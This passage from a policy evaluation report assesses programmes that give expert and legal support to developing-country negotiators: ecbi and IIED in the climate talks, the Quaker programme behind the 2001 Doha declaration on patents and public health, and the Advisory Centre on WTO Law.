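ecbi has had independent evaluations since its early years, but most of them rely on what participants said. For phase II, from 2008 to 2010, ecbi published an independent evaluation together with its own report on six years of results. The second report used testimonials from participants, which ecbi had collected while preparing for the next phase. That is a poor way to find failures, since people who got little from a programme are less likely to write in its favour.

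Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, paid for a review of ecbi's activities from 2011 to 2013. According to ecbi, the reviewers found that the programme had helped developing-country negotiators agree joint positions, which had affected decisions in the talks. Participants valued ecbi because it did not push its own agenda and let them talk openly outside the formal sessions, and they gave examples of greater trust. The claim that decisions were affected is stronger than anything in the German review because it reaches rung four, but there is no example of a changed decision in ecbi's summary.

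The evaluation of phase IV came out in January 2019. Oxford Climate Policy (2019), one of the organisations behind ecbi, reported that the programme was meeting its agreed outcomes and often surpassing them. The evaluators also noted unplanned benefits, as participants made contacts, passed information on to colleagues and received informal help when negotiations were stuck. The informal help is the most interesting benefit for a funder, because it suggests that a standing network may be useful in ways that a course is not. Showing how much difference the help made would require a traced example that identifies the sticking point and the people who resolved it.

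The German review is the most open about its limits. Scheller interviewed two people, one from a partner organisation and one from the target group, and otherwise relied on the project's own documents. According to these, 317 negotiators, 77% of those the project approached, gained relevant information and skills. In follow-up interviews with fewer than 30 participants, 96% said they had used their skills in the negotiations. The project also recorded 16 examples of women taking a more active part, against a target of six. Scheller thought some of the targets were rather low.

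Some examples concern trainees' work in their own countries. One from Benin used negotiating skills to cooperate better with private companies, and another started a process to change national rules for reporting under the climate convention. These cases approach rung five, although they come from the project's own interviews.

Scheller scored the project out of six on three criteria, giving it 5.8 for effectiveness, 2.5 for impact and 4.6 for sustainability. The impact score is a weighted average of only two marks, because Scheller left two other sub-criteria unscored. The project received 1 for its effects on the climate, weighted at 40%, and 5.5 for the spread of its methods, weighted at 20%, which gives (0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 5.5) / 0.6 = 2.5.

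Scheller blames the low score on the rating system, and a workshop can't reasonably be expected to cut emissions. But the project's documents also ruled out better negotiating results as a goal, which Scheller accepted as realistic because a project of this design was not likely enough to produce them. The 5.8 for effectiveness therefore reflects that the project taught many people skills they said they used. It doesn't measure whether their countries got more from the talks, even though the project's wider purpose was to put vulnerable countries on a more equal footing.

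The sustainability score has a similar gap, because Scheller had no data on how many trainees stayed in their institutions. Scheller still gave high marks, partly because ecbi kept up an alumni network and former trainees became mentors. The review recommends systematically checking how many trainees stay. This should be easy, at least for attendance at the talks, because the project could look for its trainees' names in the UN's participant lists.

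### Mentoring new negotiators

IIED has more recently added individual mentoring to the workshops, as ecbi did for women delegates at the end of phase IV, according to ecbi's *Annual Report 2019/2020*. IIED's *From rookie negotiators to UN influencers* (2024) describes how, in 2022, IIED and the Women's Environment & Development Organization supported 11 new LDC negotiators, ten of them women. The programme paid for them to attend the technical session in Bonn in June and the summit in Egypt in November. Each had an experienced LDC delegate as a mentor, whom they met every day during the sessions. The group also met daily to compare notes.

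Sandra Isingizwe of Rwanda followed the talks in Bonn on transparency, the rules for how countries report their climate action. She then joined monthly meetings of the LDC Group's transparency team and practised in a mock negotiation just before the summit in Egypt. There, the group's lead negotiator on transparency was chairing the session and could not argue for the group, so she asked Isingizwe to speak for all 46 LDCs. Isingizwe presented the group's views at several meetings, and the final decision reflected them.

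IIED presents this as a success, and for Isingizwe it clearly was. The effect on the text is harder to judge. The transparency team had already worked out the position, and the lead negotiator might have found another speaker without her. The programme may therefore have supplied a capable delegate at the right moment without changing the outcome. Isingizwe also came from an NGO, The Green Protector, so her new skills did not automatically strengthen a Rwandan ministry. She took part again the following year through the programme's open call, so it is unclear whether she could have continued without support.

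New negotiators from outside government may also lack a clear mandate in their delegation. weADAPT's *Intergenerational climate governance*, which covers young negotiators from LDCs and other countries at the 2025 summit, COP30, reports that people without a clear mandate often ended up with secondary tasks. A mentor can help a delegate find useful work within the LDC Group, but only the delegate's own government can give them a mandate.

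IIED's *Emerging LDC climate negotiators shape international positions* (2025) also reports that 13 early-career negotiators contributed to national and group positions in 2024. Some took formal leadership roles on subjects such as technology and carbon markets, and some represented the LDCs on official UN climate bodies. Most reported back to their national delegations, and a couple drafted ministers' statements or briefed ministers at the summit. IIED doesn't say how many of the 13 held a formal role, or how many would have got one without the programme, which matters because senior negotiators tend to pick promising people.

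The German government's International Climate Initiative (IKI) is funding IIED's current project, which costs €1.94 million and runs from 2023 to the end of 2026. IKI's *UNFCCC Capacity Building for Least Developed Countries*, last updated in May 2026, reports 158 trainees from 45 countries, 61% of them women. In courses where the trainers assessed knowledge before and after, 71% of participants reported an improvement. This result is probably more informative than the Bangkok one, in which everyone improved, because it is less favorable.

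The same page reports seven mentees since 2023, all women, so IIED's group of 13 must include people who received other kinds of support. Mentees get an experienced partner and money to attend one or more sessions. Three went to COP30.

IKI has one figure of the kind Scheller asked for. Of 45 people who took online courses in October 2025, 35 attended COP30 in person the following month. This shows that the training reached people who would be at the talks, which the GEF project's total of 236 does not show. But delegates who sign up for a course a month before a summit often already have a place, so the training may have had little to do with their going. The attendance list for COP31 would show how many of the 35 returned a year later.

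## Expert support for the 2001 declaration on patents and public health

Expert support is easier to study in the 2001 to 2003 trade talks on patents and medicines than in the climate talks, because the subject was narrow, the main decisions came within three years, and the WTO's minutes record who proposed what. In November 2001, ministers meeting in Doha, Qatar, adopted a declaration that gave developing countries much of what they wanted, although the United States and the drug industry had opposed it. Many delegates from developing countries had spent months discussing tactics and wording with patent scholars over lunch at the Geneva office of the Quakers, a religious society known for its peace work.

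### Patents, prices and compulsory licences

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, came into force in 1995 and sets minimum standards for how members protect patents, copyright and trademarks. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which rewards research but lets the owner charge high prices. Many developing countries had relied on cheap generic copies of drugs, and TRIPS required them to introduce drug patents after a transition period.

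The agreement lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows another manufacturer to make or sell a patented product without the owner's consent. The manufacturer must normally first try to buy a licence on reasonable terms, but a government can waive this requirement in an emergency or for non-commercial public use. A government can also allow parallel imports, in which a trader buys the patent owner's own product in a country where it is cheaper and imports it without the owner's permission.

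Compulsory licences were of little use to the poorest countries because TRIPS required drugs made under them to be "predominantly" for the domestic market. A country with no drug factory could issue a licence but had no manufacturer to use it, and a factory abroad could not make the drug under a compulsory licence mainly for export.

Two disputes also made governments doubt that they could safely use these rights. In 1998, drug companies sued South Africa over a law that allowed parallel imports and encouraged generics. In *Trade Diplomacy, the Rule of Law and the Problem of Asymmetric Risks*, Abbott (2003) puts the number of companies at 39 and argues that the law plainly complied with TRIPS. In February 2001, the United States began a WTO case against Brazil over its provisions for compulsory licences.

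### The Quaker programme

The Quaker United Nations Office began working on TRIPS in 1999. Its first interest was article 27.3(b), which covers patents on plants and animals, and it took up medicines in 2001 after delegates and others asked for help. The main account of its work is in Plaisier and Wijmenga's *Evaluation of Trade-Related Technical Assistance* (2004), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry.

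The programme had one full-time assistant and half the time of the office's trade representative. Its budget for the second phase, from March 2001 to August 2002, was CHF 477,301, or about €310,000. The Netherlands paid 46% of this, and most of the rest came from the Rockefeller Foundation and the British government. The office raised another CHF 65,665 for its extra work on health.

Its main activity was a series of confidential meetings at Quaker House, at lunchtime or in the late afternoon, for 10 to 15 delegates at a time. The budget allowed for eight meetings at about CHF 2,300 each. The office held them on no fixed schedule, and more often when the talks grew intense, sometimes several times a week. Delegates said the small groups built trust and let them speak freely. They also valued the chance to meet colleagues from other continents, since delegates from developing countries otherwise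 mostly met within their regions.

The office paid a panel of four experts on patents and trade, including Abbott, as consultants. Two said they could each give 20 to 30 days a year. The experts explained the legal meaning of proposed phrases and the alternatives to them, by teleconference if they were not in Geneva. Like the Legal Response Initiative in the climate talks, they did part of the delegates' work. In the meeting notes that the evaluators saw, neither the experts nor the staff argued for a particular strategy. Many delegates contrasted this with groups such as Oxfam, which campaigned for their own positions.

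The office also published papers and held longer seminars outside Geneva. The table sets its health work beside the talks.

| Date | In the talks | In the Quaker programme |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | African Group asks for a special session on medicines | Seminar on indigenous knowledge and genetic resources |
| May to July 2001 | Special session on 20 June | Papers on generic drugs, patent disputes and drug research |
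| September 2001 | African Group and 19 other countries table a joint text | Seminar covering health; Abbott's paper on options for Doha |
| November 2001 | Ministers adopt the Doha Declaration | |
| June and July 2002 | Developing countries table rival proposals on exports | Seminar in Norway on the legal options |
| November and December 2002 | Talks on exports break down | Ten Quaker House meetings |
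| August 2003 | Members adopt the decision on exports | |

The African Group put medicines on the agenda in April 2001, and the Quakers published their first paper on the subject in May. The programme's support may therefore have helped with the declaration's text, but it probably did not influence the decision to raise the issue.

### What each side wanted and got

According to a paper by developing countries that the advocacy group Third World Network published, Zimbabwe made the April request on behalf of the African Group, and virtually all members supported it. The joint text followed on 19 September. Its central sentence was that nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent members from taking measures to protect public health".

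The United States, Japan, Switzerland, Australia and Canada circulated a different draft, which aimed to limit the flexibility to crises and emergencies. Opponents of the central sentence argued that it would create a new rule, because TRIPS did not allow health measures that broke its other provisions. The European Union's own draft took a middle position. At the end of October the two sides still disagreed about the title. In the chair's draft, which appears in the Norwegian Government's *Tripstekst til ministererklæringen fra WTO-møtet i Doha*, both "Access to Medicines" and "Public Health" were in square brackets.

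Ministers chose the broader title on 14 November. They agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect public health, and reaffirmed their commitment to the agreement in the same paragraph. This wording guides how lawyers should read the existing rules, whereas "shall" could have exempted health measures from them. The compromise still gave developing countries several concrete gains:

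- Each country may choose its own grounds for issuing compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency.
- Each country may set its own rules on parallel imports without facing a challenge.
- The least developed countries had until 2016, instead of 2006, to introduce drug patents.

The declaration left the problem of exports unsolved and required members to find a solution by the end of 2002. The coalition then split over the legal method. The African Group wanted to amend or delete the limit on exports. Brazil and 12 other countries preferred to reinterpret a different article, which they thought would involve less paperwork. The United States wanted a temporary arrangement covering only some diseases and countries.

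In October 2002, a US trade official wrote to every African government, urging them to work with Washington. Many developing countries and campaigners saw the letter as an attempt to divide them. South Africa answered in November with an unofficial paper that expressed the general position of developing countries and rejected limits on which diseases and countries would be covered. In December most members were ready to accept a compromise proposed by the chair, but the United States refused because the compromise did not limit which diseases were covered.

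The decision of 30 August 2003 had no list of diseases. Twenty-three rich countries said they would never import under the system, and 11 other members said they would do so only in emergencies. To use the system, an importing government tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is a least developed country, it also confirms that it cannot make the drug itself. If the drug is patented there, the government also issues a compulsory licence. The exporting country then issues its own licence for exactly that amount, and the manufacturer must mark the product and ship all of it to the importer. Campaigners warned that these rules left small countries with orders too small to attract a manufacturer.

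### What the Dutch evaluators could establish

Plaisier did the research in Geneva over 17 days spread across six months, and in that time she also covered two other organisations, including the Advisory Centre on WTO Law. For the Quaker programme, she interviewed delegates from 13 developing countries, two panel experts, another donor and the head of the WTO's TRIPS division. The evaluators also read minutes of the talks and some of the confidential invitations and notes. They had no comparison group, and they worked for the evaluation department of a ministry that had funded the programme.

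All 13 delegations said the programme had increased their knowledge. Several said the experts had reviewed their proposals or drafted parts of them. Some thought the support had mattered most for the Doha text and for keeping developing countries together under pressure. They also said it had been central to South Africa's paper of November 2002.

This is more specific than the testimony about the climate courses, because delegates named particular documents. But Plaisier and Wijmenga called a causal link between the programme and the results "extremely difficult" to establish, since many other things influence negotiators and governments often settle matters at a higher political level. The Quaker office did not want credit, on the grounds that anyone who claims the successes must also claim the failures. The evaluators rated the programme's effectiveness "good" and its relevance to Dutch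 policy goals "fair".

Plaisier and Wijmenga relied mainly on what delegates remembered, although their material would have allowed a stricter test. They could have looked for an unusual phrase that passed from the meeting notes into the joint text and then the declaration. Abbott's paper of September 2001 covered compulsory licences, parallel imports and technology transfer, all of which appear in the declaration, but this overlap is weak evidence because these topics would probably appear in any text on patents and medicines.

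### Delegates with little guidance from home

Delegates with looser links to their capitals generally thought the programme had influenced their strategy more. They had more say over what their country did, partly because there was not always time to consult, while other delegates reported to a government that set the position itself. The evidence is thin, since Plaisier interviewed nobody in the capitals and the report gives no numbers, but the pattern makes sense because a delegate with no instructions can in effect decide the country's position after hearing an expert's advice.

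*The Role of International NGOs in the Intellectual Property Policy-Making and Norm-Setting* (Matthews, 2007) draws on more than 60 interviews with campaigners, governments and international bodies. Matthews found that delegates who got little advice from home relied on international NGOs for information, and some sent the NGOs' briefings home to inform officials. Matthews found no substantive evidence for skeptics' claim that NGOs wrote proposals that delegates did not understand and could not defend.

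When delegates have weak links to their capitals, funding expert support can build influence quickly, but that influence is fragile. As with the LDC Group's climate positions, officials who took no part in shaping a policy have less reason to defend it. Powerful countries can also approach those officials directly. Abbott describes how strong members bypassed the Geneva talks by visiting national capitals, and the letter to African governments did much the same in writing. Expert help lets a delegate answer an argument in Geneva, but the delegate may not hear about a threat made to a minister at home.

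The contacts were also easy to lose. Matthews found that they depended on individuals and that new delegates often did not share their predecessors' interest in patents. The Quaker programme also depended on individuals, and its only full-time employee was due to leave at the start of 2004, just as its director retired.

### Which countries took part

According to the participant lists that the evaluators saw, about 12 developing countries, mostly larger ones, attended almost all the meetings. Some least developed countries came regularly but were not part of this core group. The office invited delegations that were already active because they could influence the outcome. The evaluators therefore could not tell whether the meetings had made delegates more active or whether the delegates who came were already active.

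The Agency for International Trade Information and Cooperation, another organisation in the same evaluation, instead served the countries with the least trade expertise, including some with no office in Geneva. It wrote short notes in three languages and answered questions. The evaluators found that it had increased delegates' knowledge but that those countries were still not very active in the WTO, and they rated its relevance "weak". The comparison suggests that expert advice works best for governments that already have someone able to use it, although the two organisations also differed in subject and method.

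Choosing active countries has a drawback. Some of the delegates Matthews interviewed felt that NGOs concentrated on the larger delegations and left out the rest. Small countries could still gain from the declaration, which applies to every member, but benefiting from a rule that others negotiated does not build their own capacity.

### Other explanations for the declaration

*Reframing the issue*, a chapter by Odell and Susan Sell (2009), describes the result as a puzzle, in which a coalition without obvious power made significant and unexpected gains. The Quaker lunches explain at most a small part of those gains.

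The South African lawsuit is probably the most important alternative explanation for the declaration. According to *“Rights” and wrongs* (Forman, 2008), the case and the public anger it provoked changed how the world approached AIDS treatment in sub-Saharan Africa. The timing fits, since the companies dropped the case in April 2001, the month of the African Group's request. The case gave African governments a reason to seek a clearer text and made it embarrassing to oppose them.

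The US case against Brazil added to the pressure, although Washington withdrew it on 25 June, five days after the special session. Public campaigns contributed to both retreats. During the Doha meeting, the MSF Access Campaign's *TRIPS* (2001) publicly backed 71 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries insisting on the "nothing shall prevent" wording.

The anthrax attacks in the United States in the autumn of 2001 came too late to explain the joint text but may have weakened the opposition to it. Letters containing the bacteria killed five people, and the US government suggested that it might issue compulsory licences for ciprofloxacin, the drug used for treatment. Bayer, the manufacturer, then offered a 50% discount, according to SECTION27's *The Promise of Doha*. Negotiators from developing countries accused Washington of a double standard. Its threat to use compulsory licences at home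 made it harder for the US to argue that poor countries should not use them.

These events help explain why rich countries gave way, but not why about 50 governments backed a single text good enough to negotiate from. The Quaker office's senior consultant said that without the office's work, there would probably have been more proposals, and weaker ones. The consultant was not impartial, but the claim is plausible and modest.

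The programme's work on its other subject, article 27.3(b), provides a rough check. The same staff used the same methods, but by 2004 the review of that article had produced no major result. Delegates disagreed about whether the talks were ready to advance. With no lawsuit, epidemic or mass campaign behind the issue, lunches and expert papers were not enough. The issue was still on the Quaker United Nations Office's agenda in 2016, when the office's *Access to seeds* looked back to Doha for lessons on protecting farmers.

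### Use of the new rules

Morin and Gold (2010), in *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment*, report that governments and companies used the export system only once in the six years after the 2003 decision, when a Canadian company got a licence to supply Rwanda with 260,000 packs of an HIV drug. From 54 interviews, they concluded that many of those involved had expected the system to fail. Each side had publicly committed to finding a consensus, so it preferred a flawed agreement to being blamed for blocking one. Matthews adds that developing countries did not follow the NGOs' advice on the 2003 decision, although the two groups had worked closely together before Doha.

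A single licence does not by itself prove the rules were useless. Many countries did not need the system because Indian companies were already selling cheap versions of drugs that had no patent in India. A government can also use the possibility of a licence to bargain. Soon after the decision, Abbott reported that Brazil was preparing to import drugs under a compulsory licence while negotiating lower prices with the patent owners.

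Governments also made little use of their rights because they feared retaliation. Abbott thought the paperwork was manageable, and that governments worried more about losing trade or loans. Three years later, Intellectual Property Watch's *Views Mixed On WTO Doha Declaration On Public Health After Five Years* quoted a panellist who warned countries that tried to use their rights, "you will be coerced not to use them."

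Governments also gave up some of what they had won. A contribution published by the South Centre (2022), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, concluded that the declaration's promise had "failed to materialise", partly because rich countries had put stricter patent rules into trade agreements. National laws, such as those in francophone Africa, matter just as much. Matthews found that NGOs had less influence on officials in the capitals than on delegates in Geneva, and that industry groups were more prominent in training those officials.

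During the Covid pandemic, developing countries tried to repeat their 2001 success. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending TRIPS rules on patents, trade secrets and other rights for Covid vaccines, treatments and tests. The decision that ministers adopted in June 2022 was much narrower. For five years, it lets eligible developing countries authorise production of Covid vaccines without the patent owner's consent and export any share of the output. Members postponed a decision on treatments and tests and later failed to agree on one. By June 2022 the worst shortage of vaccines had passed, and the decision did little to increase production.

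The export provision waives the same domestic-market limit that the 2003 decision was meant to address, which suggests that governments did not think the 2003 system was adequate in an emergency. India and South Africa showed they could still set the agenda and get a text adopted almost 20 years after the Quaker meetings, although they won less than they had asked for. Both were already influential in the WTO before the programme began, so their success is weak evidence of what such support would do for a government with two diplomats in Geneva.

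## A permanent legal service for trade disputes

A country gains little from a rule it cannot enforce. A WTO member can bring a legal dispute when another member violates its rights, but few small governments employ specialist trade lawyers. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law has supplied such lawyers to developing countries since 2001. The WTO publishes who files each dispute, against whom and how far it gets, so researchers can test the Centre's effect more directly than the effect of the Quaker lunches.

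### What a dispute involves and costs

A dispute usually starts when exporters lose sales because of a foreign government's measure. A common example is an antidumping duty, an extra tax on imports that the importing country considers unfairly cheap.

The exporters' government first asks the other government for consultations, which last up to 60 days. If these fail, it can request a panel of experts. The WTO's timetable allows 45 days to set up the panel and six months for it to reach its conclusions. These become binding within 60 days unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. Until 2019, either side could first appeal to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven members heard each case. A government that loses must change its measure or negotiate compensation. If it does neither, the winner can ask for permission to impose limited trade sanctions. Under this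 timetable, a dispute without an appeal takes about a year.

Plaisier and Wijmenga's 2004 study of the Quaker programme also covered the Centre. The Centre's lawyers expected to spend 23 to 70 hours on consultations, 149 to 401 on a panel and 240 to 635 on an appeal, for a total of 412 to 1,106 hours. The table multiplies these totals by the Centre's hourly fees at the time.

| Client | Fee per hour | Cost of all three stages |
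|---|---|---|
| Least developed country | $25 | $10,000–28,000 |
| Member with a small share of world trade | $100 | $41,000–111,000 |
| Member in the middle category | $150 | $62,000–166,000 |
| Member with high income or a large share of trade | $200 | $82,000–221,000 |
| Developing country that has not joined | $250–350 | $103,000–387,000 |

Bangladesh's dispute with India over batteries shows why the discount matters. Bangladeshi companies sold India about $315,000 of batteries a year until an Indian antidumping duty wiped out the trade, according to Bown and McCulloch's *Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law* (2009). A full dispute could have cost $277,000 at the lowest rate for non-members, which is most of a year's sales, but no more than $28,000 at the rate for least developed countries. Bangladesh filed the dispute in 2004 with the Centre's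 help, and the two governments settled.

These sums leave out the time of a country's own officials and the fees of the technical experts governments often need in disputes over food safety or product standards. The Centre set up a separate fund that paid 90% of the cost of experts for the least developed countries and 20% for the richest members.

### Why the Centre is separate from the WTO

Dutch and Colombian diplomats in Geneva began discussing a legal service in 1998. The WTO's secretariat has to stay neutral, so it cannot help one member build a case against another. Venezuela proposed an independent unit inside the secretariat, but the countries involved chose a separate intergovernmental organisation. Twenty-nine of them signed its founding agreement in December 1999, and it opened in July 2001. Bown and McCulloch think this separation also shields the Centre from the politics of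 other WTO business, especially trade negotiations.

The Centre gives legal opinions (free for members and least developed countries), represents governments in disputes, and trains officials. Its first course met for two hours a week over six months, and 22 officials earned a certificate. The Centre spent only CHF 1.6 million in 2002, and by the end of 2003 it had seven lawyers and two support staff.

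Most of the rich countries that joined paid $1 million each into an endowment. Developing countries paid between $50,000 and $300,000, depending on their income and share of world trade. Donors also covered the running costs for the first five years, and the founders expected investment income and fees to cover them after that. Plaisier and Wijmenga doubted that this would work, because the endowment had earned less than the expected 6.5% a year and fee income was low, as the lawyers were spending more time than planned on free advice.

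The endowment prevents donors from influencing which disputes the Centre takes on. Its clients filed five disputes against the EU between 2001 and 2008, although several EU governments had helped pay for it. The Centre's director and chairman said that some rich countries had refused to join because they felt they would be funding their opponents.

The Centre can also advise a government not to sue, or to drop weak arguments, which a private firm that charges by the hour has less reason to do. Several delegates told Plaisier that the Centre had talked them out of cases. The number of disputes its clients file is therefore an imperfect measure of its work. The number they win is also imperfect. The director thought the Centre would avoid risky cases if donors judged it by wins.

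### Evidence that legal capacity matters

The case for the Centre depends on the idea that poor countries bring too few disputes because they lack lawyers and trained officials. Researchers had usually estimated a country's legal capacity from its income per head or the number of its delegates in Geneva. In *Does legal capacity matter?*, Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009) instead surveyed all WTO members about their professional staff, how they organised trade work at home and in Geneva, and their experience of WTO matters and disputes. They combined the answers into an index, which did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures.

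The survey also asked delegations why the most powerful members had an advantage in disputes. Busch's summary, *Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement*, reports that 88% chose reasons to do with legal capacity, such as experienced officials and money for litigation, while 48% chose reasons to do with market power, such as the ability to apply political pressure. Delegates could choose both. They may also have been more willing to say that their mission needed more lawyers than to admit that their government feared political pressure.

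Better evidence comes from what governments did. Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2008), in an earlier paper also called *Does Legal Capacity Matter?*, applied their index to 1,321 antidumping investigations that 17 WTO members opened between 1995 and 2005 against firms in 33 countries. Countries with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge these measures at the WTO. Their firms were also less likely to face an investigation, which suggests that a government's ability to sue deters others from targeting its exporters.

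The first of these results may partly reflect reverse causation, because the survey's measure of capacity included litigation experience, which countries gain by filing disputes. The deterrence result is less open to this objection, since a country does not choose whether others investigate its firms. It also implies that a count of disputes misses part of the benefit of having good lawyers.

Guzman and Simmons (2005), in *Power Plays and Capacity Constraints*, tried to separate a lack of capacity from a fear of powerful countries. They assumed that a government files a dispute when

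K − P − C > 0

where K is the expected gain, P is the political cost, such as retaliation by the defendant, and C is the cost in money and staff, which is a heavier burden for a government with few of either. If C is the main obstacle, poor countries can afford only the most valuable cases, so they will mostly sue countries with large markets. If P is the main obstacle, they will avoid powerful countries and sue weak ones.

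Their data covered 352 pairs of complainant and defendant from 1995 to 2004. After controlling for factors including the trade between the two countries and the subject of the dispute, they found that smaller economies tended to sue larger ones. On their main estimate, if one complainant had half the GDP of another, the economies it sued were typically about a third larger than those the other sued. The result held when they measured capacity by the number of WTO delegates or embassies instead.

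This is good evidence that fear does not push small countries towards weak defendants. Guzman and Simmons accept that fear might stop some countries from filing, and those countries would not appear in their data. Bown (2005) found that a country's ability to retaliate, its legal capacity and the value of the exports at stake all affected whether it took part in disputes.

### The Centre's first seven years

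Guzman and Simmons also checked whether the Centre had changed whom its eligible countries sued, and found no significant effect. They warned against reading this as failure. The Centre might help a poor country bring its first case, probably against a large market, and help a more experienced country add cases against smaller markets. These effects would cancel out in the statistics.

Bown and McCulloch looked at disputes up to 2008. The Centre helped a government in 23 of the 144 disputes that members filed in that period. It acted for the complainant in 19 of them, as many as the United States filed. Developing countries filed about 11 disputes a year, down slightly from 13 before the Centre opened, while filings by the United States and the EU together fell from 20 a year to fewer than six. The Centre may have helped to keep the developing countries' number up at a time when the boom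 in world exports after 2001 gave everyone a reason to file less.

The Centre brought few new countries into trade disputes. Seventeen countries used it in disputes, and all but Chad had taken part in one before. Chad joined Brazil's challenge to the United States over cotton as a third party, a country that may submit arguments in a dispute between others. No African country had filed a dispute of its own by the end of 2008.

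The countries that changed how they used the system already had some experience with it. Thirteen countries brought a dispute alone with the Centre's help, and eight of them had previously complained only as part of larger groups, as when Latin American banana exporters followed the United States in a case against the EU. Peru, which had been a complainant once before, sued the EU by itself in 2001 over which fish may be sold as sardines, and won on appeal.

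The Centre's clients also pursued their cases further. Seven countries each took a dispute they had brought alone to a panel ruling for the first time. This may matter because, before the Centre existed, developing countries tended to settle early and win smaller concessions than rich complainants did. The losing government can also point to a ruling when domestic opponents object to a change in its policy.

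Finally, the Centre's clients sued over smaller losses. Bown and McCulloch compared 11 antidumping disputes that developing countries brought in these years. The five brought with the Centre's help concerned an average of $1.9 million in lost annual exports, compared with $20 million for the six brought without it. One large case, Argentina's complaint about Brazilian duties on resins, accounts for much of the gap, but the medians, $2.2 million and $9.1 million, still differ fourfold.

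The gap does not prove that the Centre made small cases possible. Some countries that could have used it hired private lawyers instead, and Bown and McCulloch suggest that firms with a lot at stake may already have had lawyers they trusted. If so, the Centre would have been left with the small cases. But few companies would pay market rates to recover as little as Bangladesh's battery makers had lost, so the Centre probably enabled some of these disputes.

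Bown and McCulloch acknowledge that solo cases may also have grown because countries learned how disputes work by joining earlier ones and then felt ready to act alone. The countries that used the Centre had also chosen to do so and were already interested in trade law. Plaisier and Wijmenga, who could study only the Centre's first two and a half years, found that disputes filed by its members rose slightly, from 6 a year in 1995–1999 to 6.75 in 2000–2003. Their stronger evidence was that several delegates said they would not have gone ahead with some cases without the Centre.

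### Problems that lawyers in Geneva cannot solve

The Centre offers subsidised legal help, but it did not attract new countries because it supplies only the last part of what a government needs. Before the lawyers can start, a company has to discover that a foreign measure is hurting it and might break WTO rules, and then persuade its own government to act. The Centre cannot look for cases itself, because it works only with governments and may not contact their exporters without permission.

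The kinds of measure that developing countries challenge support this explanation. An importing government must notify the foreign companies affected by an antidumping duty, but a hidden subsidy to a competitor is much harder to spot. Bown and McCulloch found that developing countries often challenged the visible measures but left most disputes about less visible ones to the United States and the EU. They recommended paying for someone to monitor foreign trade measures. They also warned that cheap litigation could make the problem worse, because private law firms have less reason to look for cases that clients can then take to the Centre.

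Bohanes and Garza (2012) argue in *Going Beyond Stereotypes* that most of the remaining obstacles are domestic. In their view, the Centre has solved the narrow problem of finding lawyers, and governments now need better links with their exporters, better coordination between ministries and ways to keep experienced staff. Bohanes was a lawyer at the Centre, which has an interest in this conclusion, although both wrote in a personal capacity. But their argument fits Bown and McCulloch's results, and Guzman and Simmons had also concluded that much of the difficulty arises before a complaint is filed.

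Bohanes and Garza add that more litigation is not a goal in itself, because a country with little trade will have few disputes worth bringing, however good its lawyers are. They would judge the system by whether a government can tell when others have violated its rights and can then sue without being stopped by cost or fear. This test is useful for evaluators because a country that never files may be satisfied with its trading partners or may be unaware of violations.

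The poorest countries still rarely file WTO complaints. According to *Which Antidumping Cases Reach the WTO?* (2017), the typical complainant is an upper middle-income country suing a high-income one. Domestic obstacles are also a reason to direct aid to trade ministries and exporters' associations rather than withhold it.

### Doing the work or teaching it

The Centre does what the Legal Response Initiative does for climate delegates, but on a larger scale. It writes all or much of a country's submissions, so the country gets a professional case without having to train a litigator. Its director expected training to reduce demand for its other services in the long run.

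Delegates learned from working with the Centre. One told Plaisier that private firms often handle a dispute entirely by themselves, whereas the Centre involves the delegates. Others said they had learned the steps of a dispute and where to find information. But most said they would still need the Centre, and most expected to use it in every future dispute. Thailand, its most frequent client, had used it five times by 2008. Bown and McCulloch reasonably take repeat business as a sign of quality, but it could also be a sign of dependence.

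The Centre's clients do not reach the top rung of the ladder of results, because they cannot repeat their success without outside support. This is less of a weakness than it would be for a training project, since the Centre's support is meant to be permanent. A small country may file one dispute in ten years, so a specialist it trained would have little to do and would probably leave for a private firm. Brazil filed 24 disputes between 1995 and 2008, so it could justify training its own trade lawyers. The Centre suits countries that need this expertise only occasionally, and a shared technical service for AI would make sense for the same reason.

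Some skills cannot be shared in this way. Nobody in Geneva can decide for a government whether a market is worth fighting over or whether a dispute would damage its relations with the defendant. Delegates said that, for political reasons, they sometimes kept arguments the Centre had advised them to drop. They could do so because their governments knew what they wanted from the case.

### After the Appellate Body stopped working

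The usefulness of a permanent legal service depends on the institution that hears its cases. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, accusing it of exceeding its powers. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, so it could no longer hear new appeals after the terms of two of the last three ended in December 2019.

A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now block it by appealing to a body that cannot meet. Tunisia, a member of the Centre, won a panel ruling in July 2021 against Morocco's antidumping duties on Tunisian school exercise books, but Morocco appealed the next day.

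Some governments, including the EU, China and Brazil, agreed in 2020 to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. The first case to reach them, in 2022, was an EU complaint about Colombia's duties on frozen fries. The arrangement does not help a country in a dispute with a government that has not joined, such as the United States.

Members filed 39 disputes in 2018 and five in 2020, which left far fewer cases in which the Centre could represent anyone. The pandemic probably explains part of the fall. The Centre's deterrent value has probably fallen too, because a government has less to fear from a well-prepared opponent if it can block the ruling. A panel's finding can still help a complainant negotiate a settlement. Governments also ask the Centre whether a draft law complies with WTO rules or what a proposed treaty text would mean, and this advice does not depend on appeals. In the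 early years, the Centre's director estimated that such advice took 40% of its time, the same share as its disputes.

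## Secondments and advisers placed in trade ministries

The Advisory Centre on WTO Law can argue a government's case, but the government still needs its own people who can spot a trade problem and decide what to do about it. One way to develop them is to place someone in a ministry or diplomatic mission for months or years. Whether the country keeps the skills depends largely on who employs the person, who directs the work and where the person goes next.

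| Placement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Where people go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Geneva internships | Usually the intern's law firm | Brazil's diplomats | Back to their employer in Brazil |
| Hub and Spokes advisers | Mainly the EU | The host ministry or regional body, day to day | Another job, unless the host pays to keep them |
| ODI Fellows | The host ministry, with a top-up from ODI | The host ministry | Mostly careers in international development |
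| Mission internships | France and Ireland, through the WTO | The intern's own mission in Geneva | Depends on whether their government has a job for them |
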